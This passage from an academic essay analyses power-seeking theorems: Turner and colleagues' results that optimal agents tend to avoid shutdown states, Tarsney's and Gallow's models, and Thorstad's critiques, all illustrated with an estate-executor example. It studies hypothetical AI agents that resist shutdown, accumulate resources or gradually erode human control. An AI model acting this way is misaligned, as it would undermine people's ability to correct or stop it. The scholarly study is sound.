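where P(D, average) is the probability that some policy with the highest average reward ends up in D. If D has a further non-dominated RSD outside the copy, the reverse relation fails. The condition about shared states keeps the swap from improving some third option that belongs to neither set. In the fork, D contains staying in B and staying in C, D′ contains staying in A, and the theorem gives the result of the count above. A companion result, Proposition 6.12, does the same for POWER at γ = 1.

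Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state x in which the agent can remain for ever. If it can also remain in at least one other state, then

P(any RSD except staying in x, average) ≥most P(staying in x, average)

With a third such state, the reverse relation fails. The corollary is about where the agent stays, so the agent may still pass through x. For example, a robot that can idle anywhere in a room tends not to idle for ever at the exact centre, but it might well cross the centre. But an agent can't pass through a terminal state, so it tends to avoid entering any particular one when it could remain somewhere else. Turner and colleagues conclude that these agents tend to avoid shutdown in environments that represent shutdown as a terminal state.

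"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" uses Pac-Man as an example. It keeps the game's rules of movement but drops the score, so a reward function may give any number to any state. In the position shown, the player dies at once by going left, while thousands of recurrent state distributions (RSDs) are available in the other directions. One of the paper's corollaries implies that the agent tends not to go left, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the game's usual score.

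In the paper's version of the game, death leads to a terminal state that shows the final position, so one alternative to dying now is dying later in a different position. The corollary shows that avoiding this particular death is better under most reward functions, but it doesn't follow that staying alive for ever is better too.

Turner and colleagues left open whether more alternatives make the tendency stronger. The fork suggests that they do. Stop is strictly best only if A alone has the highest reward. If we rotate three rewards through the three outcomes, this happens in at most one of the three arrangements, so Go on is at least as good as Stop in at least two thirds of every orbit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves stronger bounds of this kind. In one small environment, it shows that avoiding the terminal state is optimal for at least three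 quarters of each orbit, where the earlier theorems guaranteed only half. It also suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

The results also hold for preference orderings over gambles that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A utility function represents each such ordering, and swapping outcomes in the ordering swaps them in the function, so the same share of each orbit favours keeping options open. However, one of the axioms requires the agent to rank every pair of gambles. The results therefore apply to each admissible utility function separately, but not to an agent that has preferences only where all the admissible functions agree.

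### Limits of the theorems

All the theorems assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely, but most real tasks are only partly observable. The theorems also assume an optimal policy, which learned systems rarely have. However, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the results to other ways of making decisions, as a later section explains.

The assumption of optimality also affects POWER. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but most people wouldn't say that an ordinary buyer has the power to win the lottery. Turner and colleagues therefore sketch a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows for each reward function. In their example, an agent can reach five final states, but reaching two of them requires finding a single action among an astronomical number. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, this version of POWER is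 1/2 if the agent acts at random, 3/4 if it knows how to reach the other three states, and 5/6 if it knows how to reach all five.

The symmetries are a strict requirement, particularly in environments with irregular chance events. Suppose that in the fork, an agent that goes on has a 90 per cent chance of getting whichever of B and C it chooses and a 10 per cent chance of getting the other. No permutation turns the certainty of A into such a mixture, so Theorem 6.13 no longer applies to the choice between Stop and Go on.

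The majority can then favour Stop. Consider the five reward functions that give 0 to one state and 1 to the rest, for an agent that maximises average reward. If A has the 0, Go on is better. If B or C has it, Stop is better, because it gives 1 and Go on gives at most 0.9. If the start or the junction has it, the two options tie. Two functions therefore favour Stop and one favours Go on, although going on still leaves the agent with a choice. Turner and colleagues leave environments that are only approximately symmetric to future work.

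Even in a symmetric environment, an action that leads to more POWER can be suboptimal more often than not. Turner and colleagues give an example with uniform rewards in which one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3. The action with more POWER is optimal with probability only 1/3. It makes one extra long-run outcome available but delays reaching the other two, so it is optimal only when the extra outcome is best. They explain that POWER is a mean over reward functions, whereas the chance of being optimal behaves more like a median. The two measures agree when the actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one set contains a copy of the other, as in the original fork.

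The results on average reward also only partly carry over to agents that discount the future slightly. POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that seeks strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues had no matching result about which actions are optimal.

The theorems contain no term for money, hardware or any other resource. Turner and colleagues limit their conjecture about resources to γ close to 1, where they expect agents to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They also state that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems would seek power. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. That prediction depends on a link between having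 more options and having power over people, but Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER takes power away from other agents.

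## Keeping options, gaining resources and controlling people

The theorems in the previous section are about options. Step 6 of the argument also mentions resources, and arguments about the dangers of AI usually go on to claim that the agent would take control away from people. But keeping options open doesn't automatically involve gaining resources, and gaining resources doesn't automatically involve controlling people. The executor can keep both ways of dividing the estate open without collecting any debts, and she can collect all of them without taking any decisions away from the daughters.

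### Positions as sets of lotteries

Tarsney treats power as the range of things an agent can bring about. A strategy specifies what the agent does at every choice point in a decision tree, and it may include random choices. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. The set of lotteries from all available strategies describes the agent's position. In the fork example, the only lottery after Stop is A for certain. After Go on, the lotteries are B for certain, C for certain, and every mixture of the two.

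An agent is more powerful when its set of lotteries is larger. Tarsney defines four relations that could count as "larger" and asks how a random agent would choose between a larger and a smaller position. A random agent maximises expected utility, and the results hold for every draw of utility functions that meets the three conditions given earlier.

| Relation | What the larger position offers | What a random agent does |
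|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery in the smaller position, and at least one more | Is more likely to choose the larger |
| Interiority | Every lottery in the smaller position, and every slight variation on it | Chooses the larger with probability 1 |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose the larger |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Is more likely to choose the larger |

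Under inclusion, the agent loses nothing by choosing the larger position, because it can still have any lottery from the smaller one. For each extra lottery, some utility functions rank it above everything in the smaller set, and agents with those functions choose the larger position. The others are indifferent and choose either position with equal probability, so the larger position is chosen more than half the time. Under interiority, the relation in the theorem described earlier, no agent is indifferent.

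The permuted relations, like the orbit theorems, can compare positions that have no lottery in common, but permuted inclusion guarantees very little. Tarsney gives an example with three outcomes. Going up gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice of two lotteries, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. If we swap the first two outcomes, the lottery from going up becomes one of the two from going down, so going down is the larger position. Yet a random agent is equally likely to go either way, because the additional lottery helps only agents that would have gone down anyway. An agent goes up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second to the first.

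Permuted inclusion is also the only one of the four relations that ranks the two positions in the fork. Neither position contains the other, but swapping A and B turns the single lottery under Stop into one of those under Go on. Tarsney's general result therefore allows even odds between stopping and going on. In this case, though, a random agent goes on two thirds of the time, as in the earlier count, whichever draw its utilities come from.

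### Where resources and survival fit

Money, energy and computing power could satisfy interiority if they made an agent better at achieving whatever it attempts. Suppose the executor can aim for any of the three outcomes, but gets the one she aims for 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent of the time. With a good lawyer, she would get the one she aims for 80 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent of the time. Her best plan is to aim for B under u1 and for C under u2, and in both cases the lawyer raises the plan's expected value from 0.72 to 0.86.

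She should therefore hire the lawyer on both admissible functions, even at some risk. If hiring the lawyer carried a chance p of some disaster worth 0 on both functions, the position would be worth 0.86 × (1 − p), which is better than 0.72 as long as p is below about 16 per cent. Tarsney defends his simpler results, which could otherwise look trivial, with the same general point that an agent may be willing to give something up or take a chance to reach a larger position.

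The inference from keeping options to gaining resources therefore works for resources that serve every purpose, though Tarsney admits that it takes a good deal of idealisation to suppose that any resource does. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so inclusion and interiority will rarely if ever rank the options that a real agent faces. Interiority is especially demanding because, if even one outcome has the same probability whatever the agent does, the set of lotteries is flat, like a line drawn inside a triangle, and has no interior.

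His case for survival uses inclusion. An agent that no longer exists can't affect anything, so only one lottery remains. If it had survived, it could presumably have produced that lottery by doing nothing, and others by acting. The case for free information is similar, because an agent that learns something can always act as if it had not. Both arguments assume that the agent cares only about the final outcome, not how it comes about.

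### Why no complete ranking exists

It would be useful to have a single number for the power of every position, such that random agents tended to choose the higher number. Tarsney's Proposition 5 rules this out. His proof uses two positions and two agents. With three outcomes, the positions work like this:

- Remove: the agent eliminates one outcome, and the other two get a probability of 1/2 each.
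- Boost: the agent picks one outcome to get a probability of 3/5, and the other two get 1/5 each.

The first agent assigns a utility of 0 to the one outcome it dislikes and 1 to the other two. The second agent assigns 1 to the one outcome it likes and 0 to the others.

| Agent | Expected utility of Remove | Expected utility of Boost |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome | 1 | 0.8 |
| Likes one outcome | 0.5 | 0.6 |

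An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the few outcomes it finds bad, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the few it finds good. A random agent will almost certainly choose Remove if nearly all the functions in the draw make an agent easy to please, and Boost if nearly all make it hard to please. Both draws can satisfy the three conditions, so neither position can rank above the other for every draw.

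Tarsney considers a sensible-looking measure that takes the highest probability the agent can give to each set of outcomes and averages these probabilities over all the sets. Remove scores about 0.69 on this measure and Boost about 0.65, but an agent that is hard to please still chooses Boost.

The same difficulty can arise within a single admissible set. Both functions in the fork example give Remove a higher score than Boost, 0.8 to 0.72, because they score the compromise A at 0.6. If a third acceptable function ranked the outcomes in the same order as u1 but scored A at 0.2, Boost would score higher, 0.64 to 0.6. With this ranking, Boost scores higher whenever A is below one third. So functions can rank the outcomes in the same order and still differ on which position is more useful, which is a problem for step 4.

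Tarsney makes an exception for agents that could gain absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An expected utility maximiser cannot be in a better position than that, because it can choose its favourite outcome. Expected utility changes smoothly with the lotteries on offer, so a position close to absolute power is nearly as attractive. If an agent has a good chance of reaching such a position, the gaps in the ranking matter much less. Even then, the agent might not try if it already expects a very good result or if trying would require large sacrifices. Tarsney thinks the general result may be of relatively little use for predicting what an agent will do in a world where many agents hold each other in check, as people and institutions do now.

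His exception also requires that the same utility function both values absolute power and directs its use. His random agents meet this condition because each keeps one utility function permanently, but an agent with an admissible set might not. Absolute power adds no value under u1 if the executor who holds it ends up choosing C.

### Three biases in randomly sampled desires

Gallow asks a similar question about an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia. In his model, a "world" is a complete way things could turn out, and Sia's desires assign each world a value. Nobody knows what she wants, so he samples these values at random under three assumptions. Every world has the same expected value, values above and below that average are equally likely, and each world's value is independent of the others. When Sia has n options, he calls a choice biased if she makes it with probability greater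 than 1/n, the chance of picking it at random.

In a one-off choice between two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, however the choice is set up. With three or more options, she is biased towards those that leave less to chance. Suppose two options lead to known worlds and the third leads to one of two other worlds, decided by a fair coin toss. If the values of all four worlds come from the same normal distribution, each known world is best about 35 per cent of the time and the coin toss about 30 per cent. Averaging two random values tends to give a middling one, so the coin toss is less often the best option and also less often the worst. The bias is limited, because each of the three options is best at least a quarter of the time.

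Gallow also finds that Sia is biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between a and b, or adopt new ones that will make her choose a. Keeping them gives her two worlds to pick from instead of one. If the values of the three worlds come from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

The bias towards having more choices later works in much the same way. In Gallow's example, Sia is offered one prize a day, and each day she either takes it and ends the game or waits for the next. Gallow gives no general figure for the bias, saying only that her chance of taking the first prize is far below 50 per cent. With ten prizes whose values are drawn independently from the same distribution, that chance is 10 per cent. With three prizes it is a third, and the game is the fork example in another form.

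He also considers series of choices. A resolute agent chooses a whole plan at the start and keeps to it, even if another looks better later. A sophisticated agent predicts what it will want to do at each later step and chooses its first step accordingly. If Sia is resolute, the results for one-off choices apply to whole plans, so any two plans are equally likely to be the better one, and plans that leave less to chance have an advantage. She still tends to wait on the first day, because nine of the ten plans begin with waiting. If she is sophisticated, she waits because she compares the first prize with the best of all the others.

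A bias toward an act doesn't necessarily make that act likely. Gallow points out that someone who is asked to name a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but unlikely to say either.

### Whether more choices mean more resources

Gallow sees no reason to expect that acquiring resources or technology would generally leave less to chance. If Sia improved her own mind, she might leave more to chance, because she can't predict what she will decide afterwards. Her survival might also leave more to chance if she is a very disruptive presence in the world. Having more choices doesn't always mean having more control. A future without people might contain fewer choices, since other agents tend to force decisions on us.

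His most striking example is a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing can lead to more choices, so she is biased towards it. If the game allows at most two rounds, and the values of its five possible endings come independently from the same normal distribution, she plays at least once about 64 per cent of the time. The result looks absurd for any agent we would actually build, but it follows from the assumption that death is on average no worse than survival. Only a guarantee of more choices, rather than the mere possibility of them, would favour survival.

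Tarsney finds some support for survival and resources where Gallow finds none, partly because they describe outcomes differently. In Tarsney's argument for survival, a dead agent and a living agent that does nothing can bring about the same outcome. Gallow prefers to include in each outcome the choice that led to it, because a real agent might care about that choice. Two different choices then never make the same lottery available, so the set of lotteries available after one can never contain the set available after the other. The sets also have no interior, because each choice gives zero probability to every outcome that includes the other choice. Only permuted inclusion can still rank the sets, and its general guarantee is no better than even odds.

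This matters for human values because the daughters may well care whether the executor raised money by collecting a debt or by selling the family home, even if the sum is the same. An admissible function that reflects this might assign a low value to the way the agent gains a resource but still assign a high value to having it.

When Gallow put a draft of his paper online, one reader objected to comparing whole plans, because nearly all of the best plans could begin by improving technology even if any two particular plans were equally likely to be the better one. The reader suggested a world described by a thousand numbers, where an agent could make a million small edits or first use a step to improve technology and then make larger ones. Gallow replied that more plans may begin with technology, but that they may also leave more to chance, and he did not know which of these opposing biases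 would be stronger. The reader then removed both by making the world predictable and keeping the number of actions the same, and still expected technology to be favored.

In a much smaller version of this world, an agent starts at 0 and has three moves, each of which adds 1, subtracts 1 or changes nothing. It can instead use its first move to get a tool, and each of its two remaining moves then adds 3, subtracts 3 or changes nothing. Without the tool it can finish on any whole number from −3 to 3, and with the tool it can finish on −6, −3, 0, 3 or 6.

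| What the agent values | How often the tool is the best first move |
|---|---|
| The whole route, with each route's value drawn independently | 1 time in 4, the same as each of the other three first moves |
| Only the final number, with each number's value drawn independently | 2 times in 9 (it is worse 4 times in 9 and makes no difference 3 times in 9) |
| Only the final number, with value rising steadily in one direction | Always |

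The first row follows Gallow's assumptions, and the tool has no advantage. In the second row it does worse than having no tool, because it leads to fewer final numbers. The tool wins every time in the third row, where similar outcomes have similar values and going further in the right direction is always better. Other readers of the draft objected to the independence assumption because they expected similar worlds to have similar values.

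Human values are often closer to the third row. If an estate worth £110,000 is better for the daughters than one worth £100,000, one worth £120,000 is probably better still. So an agent guided by acceptable versions of human values could still seek resources, consistent with Gallow's result. That result shows that the bias towards resources has to come from the content of the values, not from a bias towards options. This agrees with his conclusion that we need empirical work on what future systems will want.

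### From useful to catastrophic

Suppose that resources would help with most goals. It still doesn't follow that an agent would go after them, or that it would go far enough to endanger people. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad separates three claims that arguments about AI risk often run together:

- Goal Realization: some things would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
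- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad would find money useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Most people seek some money and influence, but very few seek to rule the world. He thinks this is partly because the idea doesn't appeal to most people.

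Gallow, whose billion-dollar example makes a similar distinction, notes that the common phrase "the agent will be incentivised" can mean either that something would be useful to have or that it is rational to pursue. Some people have objected that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources with so little downside that if they were useful, it would be rational to pursue them. He answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so the objection already assumes something about the agent's desires. The objection still has some force, because a more capable agent could get the same resources with less time and energy, whatever it planned to do with them, and that would remove some of the usual reasons for not bothering.

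Even if almost any agent has a reason to acquire some resources, the claim that it has a reason to acquire extreme amounts needs a separate defence. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin sets out Bostrom's argument for this claim in two premises. The first is that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of its goals. The second is that acquiring extreme amounts of physical resources promotes almost any goal. The conclusion is that almost any superintelligent agent has a reason to acquire them. Sharadin accepts the first premise but questions the second, which depends on what it means to "promote" a goal. He considers two kinds of account from the philosophical literature, one based on probability and one based on fit, and argues that neither supports the second premise.

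Thorstad also objects that Turner and colleagues establish a different premise from the one the risk argument needs, a problem he calls premise shifting. In his reading, their shutdown results support the claim that an agent whose goals would disempower humanity is likely to resist being switched off. That would explain why people couldn't easily stop such an agent, but it doesn't show that an agent is likely to have such goals. An agent might want power in the theorems' sense to help people or to save whales.

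Turner and colleagues' conjecture about resources would help fill the gap if it were true, but Thorstad asks for an argument that it follows from keeping options open. Even an agent that values its options might not value them enough to cause a catastrophe.

The argument about open values is less exposed to this objection in one respect, because step 6 claims only that the agent gathers resources and keeps its options, which is closer to Goal Pursuit. But it is more exposed in another, because premise 1 says that the admissible functions are acceptable versions of human values. Presumably every acceptable version counts the disempowerment of humanity as a disaster, so the agent's final values would be enough to decide against it, without premise 5. This reply relies on our knowing something about the agent's values, whereas Tarsney considers an agent whose goals are unknown. He suggests that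 if we know nothing about an agent's basic preferences, it is no more likely to dislike seeking power than to like it.

Smaller shifts of control are harder to exclude. One acceptable function might score outcomes higher when the daughters approve every payment, while another might give a higher score to a quick settlement with fewer meetings. If the executor gradually stops consulting the daughters, that may count as a harm under some functions but not others. A series of such changes could leave people with little control, even though no acceptable function would have scored taking it all at once as an improvement.

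### When one agent's options reduce another's

An agent can gain power without taking any from others. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and green peppers, but if anyone suggested other toppings, the rest would defer, so each has absolute power over the order. Once they want different toppings and stop deferring, nobody can be sure of getting olives if someone else can prevent it. Tarsney concludes that power is then at least partly rivalrous, meaning that more of it for one agent leaves less for another. He leaves open exactly when this happens.

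In the fork example, the executor and the daughters can't both control the second choice, between equal shares and division by need. If the executor keeps that choice, the daughters can settle the question only if she defers to them. If they settle it, she can no longer choose the outcome, although she may have just as much money to administer. Control over a decision can therefore be scarce even when resources are plentiful. If she recovers a forgotten debt, however, she adds money to the estate without reducing the daughters' say over it.

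Some simple experiments suggest that conflict can arise even between agents whose final goals aren't opposed. In a series of posts from 2022, Edouard Harris extended Turner and colleagues' POWER measure to two agents, one standing for a human and the other for a more dominant AI. He measured the correlation between the POWER each situation gave the human and the POWER it gave the AI. A negative correlation would mean that their instrumental interests conflict, since situations that help one tend to hurt the other. On a three-by-three grid, Harris found that when the agents' final goals were independent, their instrumental interests conflicted by default.

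This is some evidence that one agent's gaining options can leave others with fewer, even without any hostility, but a grid of nine cells is much simpler than an economy. Harris also made the AI dominant by design. Independent goals are also a poor model of the agent in premise 1, whose admissible functions are supposed to be ways of spelling out what people value. If the executor and the daughters want mostly the same things, a position that is good for one will more often be good for the others.

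Power can become concentrated even among agents that share goals. In *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, Li and Dennis studied agents that learn to work together. They point out that if training rewards only success at the task, one agent can end up in a position where its failure, or its decision to turn against the others, would ruin the result for everyone. They note that human teams often benefit from explicitly considering how power is distributed, so that nobody becomes a single point of failure, and they argue for limiting the concentration of power among artificial agents as well. An executor whom both daughters trust could unintentionally create the same problem by becoming the only person who knows where the money is.

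## Whether the theorems apply to an admissible set

Step 4 extends a claim about most reward functions to most or all admissible ones. Its conclusion is true in the fork example because going on ranks higher under both u1 and u2. But that depends on how the compromise scores under each function, and a slightly different pair of functions would reverse the ranking.

### Closure under permutation

Suppose the daughters are close to falling out, and a compromise today would keep them on speaking terms. Both readings of the will might then put the compromise first. Let v1 score A, B and C at 1, 0.8 and 0.2, and let v2 score them at 1, 0.2 and 0.8. The two functions still disagree about B and C, but each of them favours Stop. They belong to the same orbit, which has six members:

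| A | B | C | Best first choice | Admissible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Stop | Yes (v1) |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Stop | Yes (v2) |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | Go on | No |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | Go on | No |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | Go on | No |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | Go on | No |

Going on is best in four of the six cases, as in the orbit of u1 and u2. In that orbit, both admissible functions were among the four, but here they are the two for which stopping is best. So the same count can occur whether going on is best under every admissible function or stopping is.

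A set of reward functions is closed under permutation if swapping the rewards of any two outcomes in any member gives another member. The set of all reward functions is closed, but no plausible set of reward functions for human values is. Swapping the rewards that an acceptable function gives to a flourishing world and a dead one produces a function that nobody would accept as a description of what people value.

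The set containing v1 and v2 has one symmetry, since swapping B and C turns each function into the other. That symmetry reflects the open question about the will. However, the proofs pair functions that favour Stop with functions that favour Go on, so they need a swap between A and one of the outcomes beyond the junction. Indeterminacy about B and C doesn't provide that swap, which would also require that it be acceptable to exchange the values given to equal shares and the compromise.

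*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* extends the theorems to sets that are not closed by counting only the part of each orbit that lies inside the allowed set. For at least n times as many of these functions to favour the larger group of outcomes as the smaller, each allowed function that favours the smaller group must have n permutations that are also allowed and favour the larger. No two of these permutations may coincide, even if they start from different functions. If we add the third and fourth rows of the table to v1 and v2, swapping A and B turns each Stop function into a different allowed function that favours the larger group. The condition then holds for n = 1, and two functions favour each group. It holds for n = 2 with all six rows, and fails with v1 and v2 alone.

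The condition holds trivially for u1 and u2, because neither favours Stop and there is nothing to pair. To apply the theorem to a handful of functions, we first have to check what each one favours, and after that we no longer need the theorem. The theorem could be more useful for a large set that nobody can list, if we had an independent reason to think the set contained the necessary partners.

The spread of the acceptable functions also matters. Suppose the executor may mix the two original readings, giving weight w to u1 and 1 − w to u2. A scores 0.6 whatever w is, B scores w, and C scores 1 − w, so going on is better if w is below 0.4 or above 0.6. If every weight from 0 to 1 is acceptable, going on is better over 80 per cent of the range. That falls to half if only weights from 0.3 to 0.7 are acceptable, and to none if only weights from 0.4 to 0.6 are. All three sets leave the choice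 between B and C open. These percentages depend on measuring the range by w, since an admissible set doesn't determine how much each of its members should count.

### Values that depend on a few features

An objective that somebody could write down usually depends on a few features of the state, rather than giving every state its own unrelated reward. In a simple version, the reward is a weighted sum of the features. We can then permute the weights instead of the rewards of individual states, and every permuted function still depends on the same features.

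This helps the argument in some cases. Suppose the executor can save only one heirloom from auction. If she stops now, she saves the piano, and if she goes on, she can save either the clock or the painting. Any three different weights can be assigned to the heirlooms in six ways, and going on is best in four of them. The number of states in which the piano is saved makes no difference, because those states all have the same features. If nothing in the mother's values ranks her heirlooms, all six assignments may well be admissible, in which case the count does apply to an admissible set.

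The theorems can apply to an admissible set under two conditions. First, some swap of features must turn whatever the smaller group of options offers into something the larger group offers. Second, whenever an admissible function favours the smaller group, the function with its weights swapped must also be admissible.

"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" applies similar reasoning to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari adventure game in which the player collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. At the end of an episode, the agent gets a fixed reward, or weight, for each item it holds. If it stays in the first room, it can finish with nothing or with a key. If it explores three more rooms, it can also finish with a sword, with or without the key. If the weights are positive and all different, and a learning algorithm that can explore those rooms still trains an agent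 to stay in the first one, then the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping their weights then gives the agent a reason to leave. But DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no choice of weights makes its agents leave.

The result in this example depends largely on the weights being positive. A capable agent that can finish with both items does better by leaving whenever swords have any positive value, with no need for a swap. If every weight were negative, the agent would do best to finish empty-handed, and rearranging the weights would not change that. Random weights might have either sign, but acceptable versions of human values often share one. For instance, more money for the daughters is good on both readings of the will. This agreement supports gathering resources, but it comes from the content of the values and can't be derived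 by counting permutations.

The original fork fails the first condition. Suppose its two features are equality and provision for need. A has 0.6 of each, B has 1 and 0, and C has 0 and 1. Swapping the features turns B into C but leaves A unchanged, so swapping the weights never changes the first choice. With positive weights, going on is better only if one feature has more than 60 per cent of the total weight. A compromise often has this structure, since it offers some of each feature and no relabelling of the features turns it into an extreme.

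Features can also weaken the tendency. If only the estate's solvency mattered, thousands of states would fall into just two kinds, and a choice between them would split each orbit evenly.

### What holds without symmetry

Suppose the executor can still choose the compromise after going on. Going on then offers every lottery that stopping does, so it is the larger position under the relation that Tarsney calls inclusion. He used inclusion to predict the choices of random agents, but the reason an agent loses nothing by taking the larger position involves no random draw and no permutation. For any utility function u,

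the best expected utility after Go on ≥ the best expected utility after Stop

and so the inequality holds for every member of any admissible set. This is an inference from Tarsney's result, since he doesn't discuss agents with indeterminate values.

With A still available, going on scores 1 and stopping scores 0.6 under both u1 and u2. Under v1 and v2, both options score 1. Going on therefore scores at least as high as stopping under all four functions. This is a version of step 4 that covers every admissible function, including those under which A scores highest.

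This agreement holds only if gaining the extra options involves no loss. If going on lowers each score by 0.05, v1 and v2 score Stop higher, by 1 to 0.95, although u1 and u2 still score going on higher. The members of an admissible set agree on going on despite a loss only if each gains more than the loss from the extra options, and v1 and v2 gain nothing. Agreement is easier under interiority, Tarsney's stronger relation, because every function that does not score all outcomes equally then gains something. If a set of such functions is finite, its smallest gain is positive, and all its members still score going on higher when the loss is below that gain. If the set is infinite, the gains may shrink towards zero, and there may be no loss, however small, at which all its members score going on higher.

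Tarsney quotes Gallow's remark that defining power as an ability that requires no sacrifice makes its usefulness an uninteresting tautology. Still, the result for inclusion is useful here precisely because it must hold for every acceptable function. As before, though, few real choices satisfy inclusion.

Like the exception for absolute power, the result requires the agent to use the same function to rate the position and to make the later choice. If the executor uses u1 to rate the first step but u2 to make the later choice, she ends up with C, which scores 0 under u1, whereas stopping would have given her 0.6. Keeping A available doesn't help, because she would not choose it under u2.

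### Dreamland and the description of states

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, challenges the practice of counting states with an example he calls Dreamland. In one of Turner and colleagues' environments, an agent can enter the room on its left, enter the one on its right, or shut down permanently. Each room lets the agent choose where to spend its time, but shutdown is a single state, so most reward functions (in the theorems' sense of "most") favour either room over shutdown. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with a large network of states. The agent can move between any two of them in one step but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in each room, and the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Its states could be harmless internal processes, such as counting sheep.

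Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with two unattractive replies. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers could remove the danger by teaching agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy for the second reply, but it gives up the kind of counting that led to the conclusion about shutdown.

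The fork can also contain a small Dreamland. Suppose the executor can sign the compromise in black, blue or green ink. Stop then leads to three outcomes and Go on to two, so in the orbit of u1 the highest score falls under Stop three fifths of the time. But u1 itself gives all three versions 0.6 and still favours going on. Most of the functions that give Stop its majority score the compromise differently depending on the colour of the ink.

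In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner responds to a similar complaint, that the theorems seem to depend on how an observer chooses to describe an environment. If we described the game-over screen in Pac-Man as a huge number of different states that merely look alike, optimal policies would tend to lead to immediate death. Turner answers that the observer doesn't choose the Markov decision process (MDP). The designers' encoding of states and actions for the agent, together with the dynamics of the task, determines it. If the agent receives only one game-over screen, no reward function on that encoding can assign different rewards to hidden versions of the screen. Turner accepts that if the encoding did distinguish "5 googolplex" versions, optimal policies would tend to lead to immediate death.

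By this standard, Dreamland is a new environment rather than another description of shutdown. Turner could therefore accept that most reward functions on its states favour entering it, but add that this wouldn't make Dreamland a reliable safety measure, since engineers would still have to deal with the one function their agent had actually learned. But that reply also weakens the original warning, because counting functions then gives equally little evidence about whether a particular agent will avoid shutdown.

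The same post quotes another objection, about a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the state includes the contents of the blog, different sequences of actions never lead to the same state, and the objector concludes that every state has equal power. Turner again answers by looking at what the agent receives. If the blog is not part of the agent's encoded state, we can't add it just to change the count.

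This determines the model once somebody has chosen an encoding, but a designer could choose among several, and a richer one allows more reward functions. The encoding is also the wrong standard for human values. An AI that watched the executor's desk through a camera could tell the three inks apart, so it could have a reward function that preferred green, but no acceptable version of the mother's values prefers green. When we count for an admissible set, it seems better to treat two outcomes as different only if some admissible function scores them differently. The three signatures then count as one outcome, and so do the equally pointless states of a Dreamland. Closure remains a problem, because we can know which outcomes differ without knowing which swaps between them are acceptable.

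### Whether permutations predict behaviour

Even if everyone agreed on the list of states, an agent would act on its own values, not on permutations of them. Thorstad develops this objection in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, where he calls the permutations "motivationally inert". He imagines an agent in the two-room environment that values shutdown at 3, two of the states on the left at 2 each, two on the right at 1 each, and everything else at 0. This agent shuts itself down. Under many permutations of its values, it would enter one of the rooms instead, but it has no reason to act on those permutations.

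Thorstad (2024) distinguishes an internal reading of the count from an external one. On the internal reading, the count describes how a given agent will behave. But an agent that is unsure of its rewards gives some weight to each function it takes seriously, so a permutation with no weight doesn't affect its choices. On the external reading, the count describes what could easily have happened if the designers or the training environment had been different. This could matter for prediction, but only if design or training could easily produce permuted values by mistake.

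Thorstad doubts that an agent could easily have had the permuted values. Suppose he can either help an old lady across the street or rob her, and values these outcomes at 1 and −100. Swapping the values gives a person who mildly approves of robbery and detests helping, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have become that person. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most permutations favour a crime, yet he is hardly more likely to commit one. Adding options to the fork has a similar effect. If going on led to B, C and nine ways of wasting the estate, each of which v1 scores at 0, the share of v1's orbit that favours going on would rise from two thirds to eleven twelfths, but v1 would still favour Stop.

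An agent with an admissible set complicates the internal reading a little, because it consults several functions. If it followed a rule that gave each function a vote, the count could affect its choice. But the agent guided by v1 and v2 consults only those two. The other four members of the orbit are not part of its values, so the rule would not count them.

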